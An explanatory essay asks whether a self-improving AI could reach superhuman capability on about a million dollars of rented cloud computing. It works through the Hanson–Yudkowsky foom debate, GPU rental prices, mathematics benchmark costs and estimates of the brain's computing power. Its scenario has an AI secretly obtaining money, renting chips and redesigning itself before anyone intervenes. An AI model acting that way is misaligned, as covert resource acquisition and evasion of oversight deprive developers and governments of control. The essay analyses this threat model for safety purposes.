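# Could a self-improving AI become superhuman on a million dollars of cloud computing?

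## The scenario and the claims to be judged

In the hypothetical scenario of cheap recursive self-improvement, an AI system that can do AI research works out a better design for itself, spends about a million dollars on rented computers to implement it, and ends up more capable than the best humans. It obtains the money itself, and nobody notices until the process is over. The process is "recursive" because each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. Writers often call a very fast version "foom".

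The price matters because it affects how easily governments could monitor the process. If the process needs a data centre worth billions, only a few large companies can host it, and a government could watch them. If it needs only a million dollars of computing, there are very many places to watch. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects that if someone finds a cheap enough method, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

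### The vocabulary of the estimates

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. Training is the computation that produces the weights. The developer runs the program on huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file can run, copy or modify the model without repeating the training.

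Engineers count both kinds of work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many operations at the same time. Cloud companies charge for them by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU rented for one hour.

Training a model takes far more computing than using it to produce one answer (inference), and much of what follows depends on this difference. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token (a word or piece of a word) and inference takes 2. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on ten trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand-token answer would take 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run would use as much computing as thirty billion such answers.

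### Where the idea comes from

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. The inference is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it contains no quantities. It would hold even if each new design needed a thousand times the computing of the last, or ten times the research for a one per cent improvement. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later treated this gap as a question about returns on reinvested intelligence.

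Yudkowsky had given Good's idea a more concrete form long before that. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined the term "seed AI" and explained it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The AI uses the intelligence gained from each redesign to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes able to create nanotechnology. LessWrong's *Seed AI* adds that the program would probably start with minimal intelligence. This version includes a hardware limit that Good's argument lacks, and on a fixed stock of computers every gain has to come from software.

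The scenario of a small project in a basement comes from a long argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, conducted on a shared blog in 2008 and face to face in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges. In the 2011 session, Yudkowsky described a programming team much like the small AI teams of the day. The team finds some deep insights, combines them with published work, and goes down to its basement to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He imagined the critical prototype running on an ordinary two-gigahertz processor. In 2013, Hanson restated the scenario more starkly, as a cheap, unnoticed machine of low ability that becomes able to take over the world in something like a weekend.

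Hanson had put the growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week, but Yudkowsky's own claims were less strict about time. He answered that he had in mind some years to bring the AI to a critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it reached nanotechnology. He also wrote that his core argument would still hold if the rise took two years. A slower rise is more plausible as engineering, but it would be harder to keep secret. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

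The dispute rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky guessed that the field needed about ten more insights, each on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality, to build a working mind. Hanson thought that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power, and only a little from architecture. One of his examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed tools that would help a team build better tools. Engelbart's group showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

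These two views imply very different budgets. An insight may cost almost nothing to apply once somebody has it, whereas knowledge and computing have to be paid for. In 2008 Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Most people in AI safety have since moved towards Hanson's estimate or below it. Byrnes, who still defends much of the old picture, reports that the great majority of his colleagues consider it between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified.

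The million dollars is a round number, not a figure anyone has proposed. It would buy far more computing than the basement machine in the older claim has, though it is a tiny budget for an AI company. If a million dollars' worth of computing is far too little, so is the basement machine's single two-gigahertz processor. If it is enough, the basement version would still need a separate argument.

### Four links in a chain

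The scenario requires four things to hold together:

- An AI exists that can do AI research well enough to improve on its own design.
- It finds a redesign that gives far more capability per unit of computing.
- It gets hold of about a million dollars, and that sum covers the redesign, failed experiments included.
- Nobody steps in before the work is finished, whether a developer, a cloud company, a bank or a government.

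Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in a pathway of this kind needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. An AI that writes excellent research code is good evidence for the first step, but hardly any evidence that a large, cheap redesign exists.

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a suitable AI exists. If it does, the judge gives it a 10 per cent chance of finding a redesign that fits the budget. If it finds one, it has a 50 per cent chance of getting the money, and if all that happens, a 50 per cent chance of finishing undisturbed. The product is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225, a little over 2 per cent. The redesign is the largest source of doubt in this example because it cuts the result by a factor of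 ten. The last two links together cut it by a further factor of four, so the product would be only 22.5 per cent even if the redesign were certain.

The word "given" matters because a judge who multiplies four separate guesses treats the links as unrelated, although an AI able to redesign itself is presumably also better than most at earning money. The opposite mistake is to assume that the AI starts with powers it is supposed to have only at the end. The million has to come in before the redesign is complete, so the unimproved system has to earn it and escape notice. Answering "a superintelligence would find a way" at the funding step makes this mistake. A gradual version, in which a small improvement brings in some earnings and the earnings pay for the next improvement, avoids the circularity. But then every round has to pay for itself, and there is more time in which somebody might notice.

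### Superhuman at what?

"Superhuman" means better than the best humans, so what it means for an AI to be superhuman depends on the task. Programs that are superhuman at a single task are common. For example, a chess program on a phone beats the world champion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman in single domains. It does not count them as superintelligent because they are superhuman only in those domains. If the scenario involved only this kind of ability, few people would mind, and the answer would be yes for many tasks.

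Superhuman capability in AI research means beating the best human researchers at finding and testing improvements to AI. This is only one field, but a system that excelled in it could use that skill to improve itself. It could still be mediocre at law, negotiation or running a business, which would affect whether it could raise a million dollars. It would also still need computing to run experiments, however good its ideas were.

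The widest meaning covers nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ on what the AI must outperform. Good compared his machine with any single person. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise raise "human level" over time. Even 10,000 experts would do 100,000 person-years of work in that time. If the million dollars also had to pay for one demonstration at that level, it would have to buy the equivalent of expert labour at no more than ten dollars per person-year. Superhuman AI research is a lower standard, and a believer in the scenario may hope that a system that meets it will earn the money needed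 to reach the higher one.

Shifts between meanings of "superhuman" are easy to spot. For example, someone cites a superhuman result in a game or on a set of mathematics problems, then describes the same system as able to outwit governments.

### Three places to start

What the million has to pay for depends on where the AI begins.

A self-improving AI might build a new kind of AI and train it from scratch. The budget would then have to cover the whole training run and all the failed attempts before it. That would be hard with the methods behind today's large models, but it might be easy with some method nobody has discovered yet. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like design would need about one gaming GPU. His scenario doesn't require recursive self-improvement, because human researchers could discover the method and the new system would be powerful almost at once.

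Alternatively, an existing model might modify itself. Somebody else has already paid for the original training, and the million dollars goes on further training, experiments and running the resulting models. This is the nearest modern equivalent of the seed AI. The AI needs access to its own weights, and the estimate depends on how much anyone can improve a trained model for a small fraction of what its original training cost.

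Alternatively, a laboratory may have already made the model superhuman on its own computers and at its own expense, so that the model only needs somewhere else to run. Genewein and colleagues point out that this is possible in principle, since the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer and a copy can carry over the memory as well as the code. The million dollars would then be spent only on inference. For the invented model above, a thousandth of the training bill would still buy thirty million answers, which makes the budget question nearly trivial. However, Genewein and colleagues also allow that a superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and a million dollars spread over millions of copies is less than a dollar each.

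The most common error in discussions of the scenario is to confuse this relocation of a finished model with the other two cases. People usually argue that because a superintelligence could run on a modest cluster of machines, one could arise on a modest cluster. This draws a conclusion about training from a premise about inference. Asking who paid for the step that made the model superhuman avoids the error. If a company paid for it with a company's budget, then the million dollars only paid to move a model that was already superhuman.

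Sceptics can make the opposite error. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, costs vastly more than a million dollars, which is a fair argument against training a superintelligence from scratch on that budget by present methods. But the argument leaves self-modification open and doesn't apply to relocation, so it doesn't show that a million-dollar superintelligence is impossible.

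### The questions in order

A judge first has to fix the meaning of "superhuman", the starting point and the date, which people tend to forget. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively by their own account, that better chips and better algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. Five years at that rate give a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024, so a workload that costs a billion dollars in 2026 would cost about a million in 2031. The answer could therefore change from no to yes as costs fall. The trend may not last, though, and it describes work that AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues also note that more advanced systems might need much more computing.

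Given those choices, the first question is how large the gap is between the computing power a million dollars buys and what the task needs. The answer determines how much depends on the later questions.

1. How much computing does a million dollars buy, in FLOP, at the prices and chip speeds of the chosen date?
2. How much computing does the chosen kind of superhuman AI need? An estimator can reason from the human brain, from the cost of today's models, or from the cost of improving a model that someone else paid to train.
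3. If the need is larger than the purchase, by what factor, and can better software make up a factor of that size while the budget stays fixed?
4. What have self-improving systems achieved so far, and what did the computing cost?
5. Could an AI that is not yet superhuman obtain a million dollars?
6. Would anyone notice the spending in time to stop it?

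## What a million dollars of cloud computing buys

The conversion from dollars to FLOP starts with the rental price of a GPU-hour. It also needs the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak that a real job achieves:

FLOP = (budget ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that many companies still rent out and that is still good enough for serious training. Its peak speed is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the kind of arithmetic most training uses. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the price in its title, which comes from an index of completed rentals on 16 October 2026. With 40 per cent utilisation, the calculation runs as follows:

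1. $1,000,000 ÷ $2.74 = about 365,000 GPU-hours.
2. 365,000 × 3,600 = about 1.3 × 10⁹ seconds of chip time.
3. 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in each of those seconds.
4. 1.3 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁴ = about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The same sum would rent about 500 chips for a month or 42 for a year. Training the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model described earlier, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would cost about $11 million at this rate. A million dollars would cover training a 30-billion-weight model on 2.9 trillion tokens, if the first attempt worked.

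### Peak speed and real speed

People often leave out utilisation. Chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and one broken chip can halt a whole job until somebody restarts it from the last saved state. Without the factor of 0.4 for utilisation, a million dollars appears to buy 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is two and a half times too much. Nvidia's data sheet gives a headline speed of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the H100, but the chip reaches it only if half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern, which isn't the case in ordinary training. Anyone who uses the headline speed and also leaves out utilisation gets a total five times too high.

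Readers can catch the error by dividing the claimed total by the number of chips and the number of seconds they ran. For an H100, a result much above 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s needs an explanation. One legitimate explanation is that some developers do part of their training with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the chip's peak speed. The 40 per cent figure assumes a competently run job. A badly written training program might reach only 20 per cent, which would halve the amount of computing the money buys.

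### Which price to use

In the same week in October, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers, according to EconoTimes. The two measures cover different companies and different days, so the gap between them doesn't just reflect negotiated discounts. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median November price of $3.92 for H100s rented on demand, meaning without a commitment, and $3.26 for reserved ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 and the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

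| Chip and price | Source | GPU-hours for $1 million | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, $2.74 (October, completed rentals) | EconoTimes | 365,000 | 5.3 × 10²³ |
| H100, $2.95 (late November) | EconoTimes | 339,000 | 4.9 × 10²³ |
| H100, $3.53 (October, advertised) | EconoTimes | 283,000 | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| H100, $3.92 (November, on demand) | Sarı | 255,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| B200, $7.99 (November, on demand) | Sarı | 125,000 | 4.1 × 10²³ |
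| B200, $9.52 (late November) | EconoTimes | 105,000 | 3.4 × 10²³ |

The highest total in the table is about one and a half times the lowest. The choice of price hardly matters if the task needs a thousand times more computing than a million dollars buys, but it matters more when someone claims that a project only just fits the budget.

A million dollars buys less arithmetic on the newer B200 chip than on the H100. At the late-November prices, a B200 costs 3.2 times as much as an H100 and does about 2.25 times as much arithmetic. Renters have other reasons to pay the premium, such as the newer systems' advantage in running very large models. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that the H100 can still offer the best performance for the money in training.

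Individual prices vary far more than median prices. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and has more memory. On 5 November, Sarı found it listed from $2.09 an hour at a small provider called Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. A million dollars would buy 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP at the first price and 1.0 × 10²³ at the second. The choice of listing can therefore change an estimate by a factor of six, so it matters whether anyone actually rents at the quoted price. "Spot" rental, in which the provider may take the chips back at any moment, costs about 46 per cent less than on-demand rental for the group of chips that includes the H100. It suits short experiments that save their progress, although restarting interrupted work uses up part of the discount.

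Professional trackers report different prices for the same chip. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites an index that priced the B300, another Blackwell chip, at $7.19 an hour in late November, while EconoTimes put it at $10.85 on November 28. S&P Global Energy launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips around the same time, saying that differences between providers, service types and contracts make comparable computing hard to price.

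### Why rents rose in 2026

Renting an H100 has become cheaper over several years, as computing usually does. SemiAnalysis' H100 index fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, according to the price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, so a million dollars went from buying about 151,000 hours to about 358,000. But the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by nearly 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 an hour to $2.35, although most people in the market had expected prices to keep falling as the faster Blackwell chips arrived.

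SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand. Companies began running open-weight models on a large scale, image and video generators used huge numbers of tokens, and programmers took up agents, models that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Supply also tightened. The price of memory chips rose several-fold in a year, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new data centres. By March it was nearly impossible to find H100s or B200s to rent on a contract of any length.

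Gopal and Jayaprakash reported in September that the cloud company Nebius would raise its prices for selected Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, its second increase in three months. According to The Business Times, the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.19 a year later, even after a dip. A million dollars therefore bought about 220,000 hours at the earlier price and 139,000 at the later one.

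Rising rents would offset part of the fourfold yearly fall in the cost of AI work that Genewein and colleagues estimate. A fourfold gain at constant rents would shrink to about 2.5-fold in a year when rents rose by 58 per cent, as the B300's did. One reason to expect further rises is that better software lets the same chip do more valuable work, so companies will pay more to rent it. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can rise a lot before demand falls.

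In November 2026 the price of renting AI chips fell, at least for a while. The United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, and data centres in Asia that had expected Chinese customers started offering their capacity to American ones. On 1 December the Chinese financial news service 财联社 relayed a report that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks (*英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌*, 2026). NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of the same report, attributes that range to one executive at a company that sells inference. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, described a smaller fall, having just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20 per cent below the October average. If the hourly price of a B200 fell by the full 40 per cent from $9.52, a million dollars would buy 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP,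 about the same as the figure at the start of this calculation.

### Renting a large block of chips

Five hundred chips may not be available to rent at the quoted price. In a large training run, the chips share one calculation and exchange results after every step, so they have to sit close together on a very fast network. Five hundred H100s would fill about 63 standard servers of eight chips each. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis, which helps AI companies find chips to rent, struggled to find even eight such servers. Half the providers it asked had sold out.

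List prices barely reflected the shortage. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis's price history was almost flat, at $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, although the entry for on-demand rental changed to "Sold Out" in February. Providers set a fixed on-demand price and seldom change it, so in a shortage the chips sell out before the price changes. In the November listings that Sarı collected, providers confirmed that chips were available for 30 per cent of the H100 offers and 15 per cent of the B200 offers. Many of the other offers had no stated availability, so these shares are lower limits.

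Long minimum contracts are a further obstacle. Most providers prefer to rent for at least a year, and Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about the industry, reports that the cloud company CoreWeave raised its minimum from one year to three. At $2.74 an hour, a million dollars pays for 500 chips for a month, 42 for a year or 14 for three years. Each option provides the same total FLOP, but a training run that takes a month on 500 chips would take three years on 14, if the model fitted on them.

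Small blocks had become easier to find by December. Brokers interviewed for The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said some developers were quietly looking for others to take over servers they no longer needed. NOWnews reports that at an event for trading GPU contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and only 23 per cent wanted to buy. SpaceX, which also rents out chips, cut its hourly price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive, 财联社 reports. Musk has an interest in saying this because he sells such clusters, but it fits the earlier trouble with large blocks. A project made of hundreds of separate small experiments could use scattered chips, but one that ends in a big training run might have to wait for machines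 even if it had the money.

### Buying answers by the token

The million dollars can also be spent on inference, which AI companies sell by the token. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that its staff, heavy users of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, paid about $5 per million tokens on average. At that rate, a million dollars buys 200 billion tokens. That total includes the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and agents reread their notes and files constantly, so only a small part of it is new text. Companies also charge several times more for tokens written than for tokens read. If a company charged $25 per million tokens written, a million dollars spent only on writing would buy 40 billion.

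Someone who buys tokens gets a model's answers but not its weights, so buying tokens doesn't let them modify the model. In the scenario, the buyer would use the tokens for research assistance: reading papers, proposing designs and writing code. The buyer could instead run an open-weight model on rented chips, at a cost that depends on the model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, has tested what this sort of spending can achieve in mathematics. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were unsolved in August 2026. He picked problems that seemed difficult and interesting, and whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. The AI had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a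 programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had an offline library of older mathematics papers, but no human help or internet access. Each attempt ended after $300 of spending, at the vendor's standard token prices, or 72 hours of working time.

Five models made one attempt at each problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, disproving problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proving problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. Its official run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then let the model try again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000. These extra attempts don't count towards the official score of 3 per cent, but they raised the number of problems solved at least once to five.

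| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All 172 attempts at the other problems failed. The model solved problem 74 on every attempt and never solved most of the others, so elevenfold spending took it from two solutions to five. Because the attempts are not independent draws, scaling up the success rate of 2 in 68 overestimates what more spending would achieve. A million dollars pays for 3,333 attempts at $300 each, which at that rate would give 98 solved problems, more than the list contains.

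The test may also understate the model's ability. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on known theorems that nobody has yet translated into Lean. The 18-page proof of one earlier AI result on an Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Progress since September has also been quick. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The page gives no cost for the outside solutions, so they can't replace the September figures in a budget.

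The results are good evidence that a few hundred dollars of inference can sometimes produce original research. However, Lean can check a mathematical proof at little cost, while a researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether a new AI design works. Splitting the million dollars evenly would buy 100 billion tokens for generating ideas and about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP for testing them.

### The cost of the failures

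The Erdős test also shows that the cost of a successful attempt can be misleading. The cheapest successes on the five open problems it solved cost $1,586 in total, or about $317 per problem. Dividing the cost of the whole test by five gives at least $44,000 per problem. Estimates of what the next discovery will cost should use the second figure, because nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed.

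It is easy to make this error with OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that Astra had solved ten open problems. The newsletter Generative AI put the computing cost at about $2,000, but the figure is weakly sourced. Lean had checked the proofs, though SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten had been through peer review. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions of this sort "a numerator without a denominator". Even if the $2,000 figure is right, a budget for new discoveries would also have to cover the computing spent on problems that Astra tried and failed to solve.

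A developer's published training cost may also cover only the final run that produced the model, leaving out small trial runs, abandoned designs and runs that crashed. Company accounts give some sense of how much spending falls outside any single run. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság. Of this, 27 per cent went on serving paid use, and the other 73 per cent, about $6.5 billion, covered training, research and free users, among other things. The published split doesn't separate final runs from experiments, so it can't be used to work out a multiplier for quoted training costs, but an estimator should ask whether those costs include the failures.

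The million-dollar project's 5 × 10²³ FLOP has to cover trial runs and failures as well as the final run. If the AI makes ten trial runs, each a tenth the size of the final one, the final run gets half the computing, about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If four full-sized runs fail before the fifth succeeds, the successful run gets only about 10²³ FLOP.

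## Estimating the need from the human brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and fits inside a skull, yet people have used brains of this design to invent farming, mathematics and computers. General intelligence therefore doesn't need a data centre, at least when the hardware is made of neurons. The design can also be only so complicated, because the genome that specifies it holds less than a gigabyte of information for the entire body. If programmers could write an algorithm as good as the brain's, a fairly modest computer ought to be able to run it.

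To put a number on this argument, an estimator multiplies the FLOP/s needed to match a brain by the number of seconds a person spends growing up and learning. The FLOP/s figure is the computing power needed to run the AI, while the product is the total computation needed to train it, which can be compared with the 5 × 10²³ FLOP that a million dollars buys.

### Counting the brain's signals

Neurons communicate in short electrical pulses, called spikes, which affect other neurons through junctions called synapses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses a "mechanistic method" that counts these signals:

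FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second through each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second through each, and by 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each spike. The product ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The FLOP per spike contributes most to this range and is the hardest input to measure. An arriving spike changes the voltage of the receiving cell by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can imitate that with one multiplication and one addition. The imitation needs more arithmetic if the exact timing of the spike or the chemistry inside the cell also affects what the brain computes, and neuroscientists disagree on how much of this detail matters.

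In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec made an estimate without using synapses. He started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement in about ten images per second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This falls inside Carlsmith's range, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

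### Why Byrnes settles on 10¹⁴

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for the lower part of Carlsmith's range. He prefers an estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses to one of 10¹⁵, which he traces to an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded up several quantities. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1. He uses 1 FLOP per spike, partly because of a model in which a neuron's branches do little more than combine yes-or-no signals.

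These choices give about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes argues that this is too high, since a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to simulate neurons. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly with thousands of times less work than it would need to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy of it struggled to make one run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Rougher copies that played the same games had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that working from the algorithm would save a factor of about 100, though he says he isn't justifying the number. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit.

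That is about the speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, which does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gives an 85 per cent chance that a gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

The 75 per cent applies only if people already know how to build such an AI and have spent about three years making it efficient. It doesn't cover the cost of training or the chance that anyone discovers the method. Even on this narrower question, his main worry is that researchers might miss a principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with enormous amounts of computing.

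Other estimates are much higher. In early 2023, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI at human parity five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects that they were imagining a scaled-up language model, since the question set a lower standard than von Neumann's ability. In a reply to Byrnes, the researcher Davidad estimated 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹⁴ synapses.

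### How much memory a mind needs

A computer also has to store what the AI knows. Byrnes originally guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, even though it has 100 trillion synapses. He reasoned that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge found in language models, such as grammar and gossip. He thought this knowledge would compress to about a gigabyte, then scaled up to the whole cortex.

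He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his 75 per cent because his reasoning had allowed for errors of this size. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so the gaming PC would have to keep most of the 100 gigabytes somewhere slower. The correction hardly affects the million-dollar budget, because two 80-gigabyte H100s could hold the larger amount.

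Learning may need far more memory than storing the finished knowledge does. Byrnes came to accept that a learning system has to keep track of a vast number of possible ideas about the world, almost all of them wrong, until the evidence favours a few. A trained network can often be compressed to a fraction of its size. The memory needed to run a finished mind is therefore a poor guide to the memory needed to train one.

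### A 286 and an insect brain

Yudkowsky has suggested that far smaller machines could be enough. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably program a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, to run human-level intelligence at human speed. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually achieved general intelligence "on a home computer from 1995", though he thought getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

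Byrnes knows of no written argument for these claims. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he doubts that this can hold enough knowledge to act like a human in a complicated world. It also looks too slow to make up for the missing knowledge by working things out from scratch each time.

Vision shows how tight the speed limit is. A small black-and-white picture of 320 by 240 has 76,800 points. A 286 running at 12.5 megahertz has about 163 clock cycles per second for each point. At 25 pictures a second, that leaves 6.5 cycles per point, fewer than a single multiplication takes. This doesn't quite rule out vision on a 286, because a clever program can process only the part of the picture that matters, much as the human eye sees sharply only in the centre. The memory limit is harder to get around than the speed limit.

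Even if Yudkowsky is right, his remark gives little support to the million-dollar scenario, because he was describing what a superintelligence could write, or what humans might write after centuries of work.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued more modestly that playing chess much better than any human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes checked this roughly, putting a network for superhuman chess at under 50 million weights, compared with about a billion synapses in a honey bee. Because chess once seemed to need the whole of a human intellect, Christiano thought it conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could easily outcompete human scientists.

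The chess example shows that a single task can require far less computation than the brain's capacity would suggest. Extending this to science is much less certain, as Christiano himself stressed. Chess has a handful of rules that a program can simulate perfectly, whereas a scientist has to learn how an unfamiliar part of the world behaves. The engineer Jacob Cannell makes the same distinction in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, arguing that a tiny program can predict Go exactly, so most of a large brain would be wasted on it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, was small once trained, but he adds that it trained on 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games of Go than any human expert.

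### Sparse brains on dense chips

Cannell accepts 10¹⁴ signals per second as the best central estimate for the brain, but denies that a chip rated at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s can reproduce them. GPUs reach their rated speed only when multiplying large, full tables of numbers. In the brain, each neuron connects to only a few of its neighbours, and most neurons are silent at any moment. A GPU simulating the brain as a full table has to store a zero for every missing connection and process the silent neurons along with the active ones.

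In his reply to Byrnes's 2023 post, Cannell estimated that the full table would have at least 10¹⁵ entries, ten times the number of synapses in the brain, and that the chip would have to process all of them 100 times a second. That makes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he is less pessimistic and equates 10¹⁴ sparse operations with perhaps 10¹⁶ dense ones. By his two estimates, replacing sparse operations with dense ones multiplies the computation needed by between 100 and 1,000.

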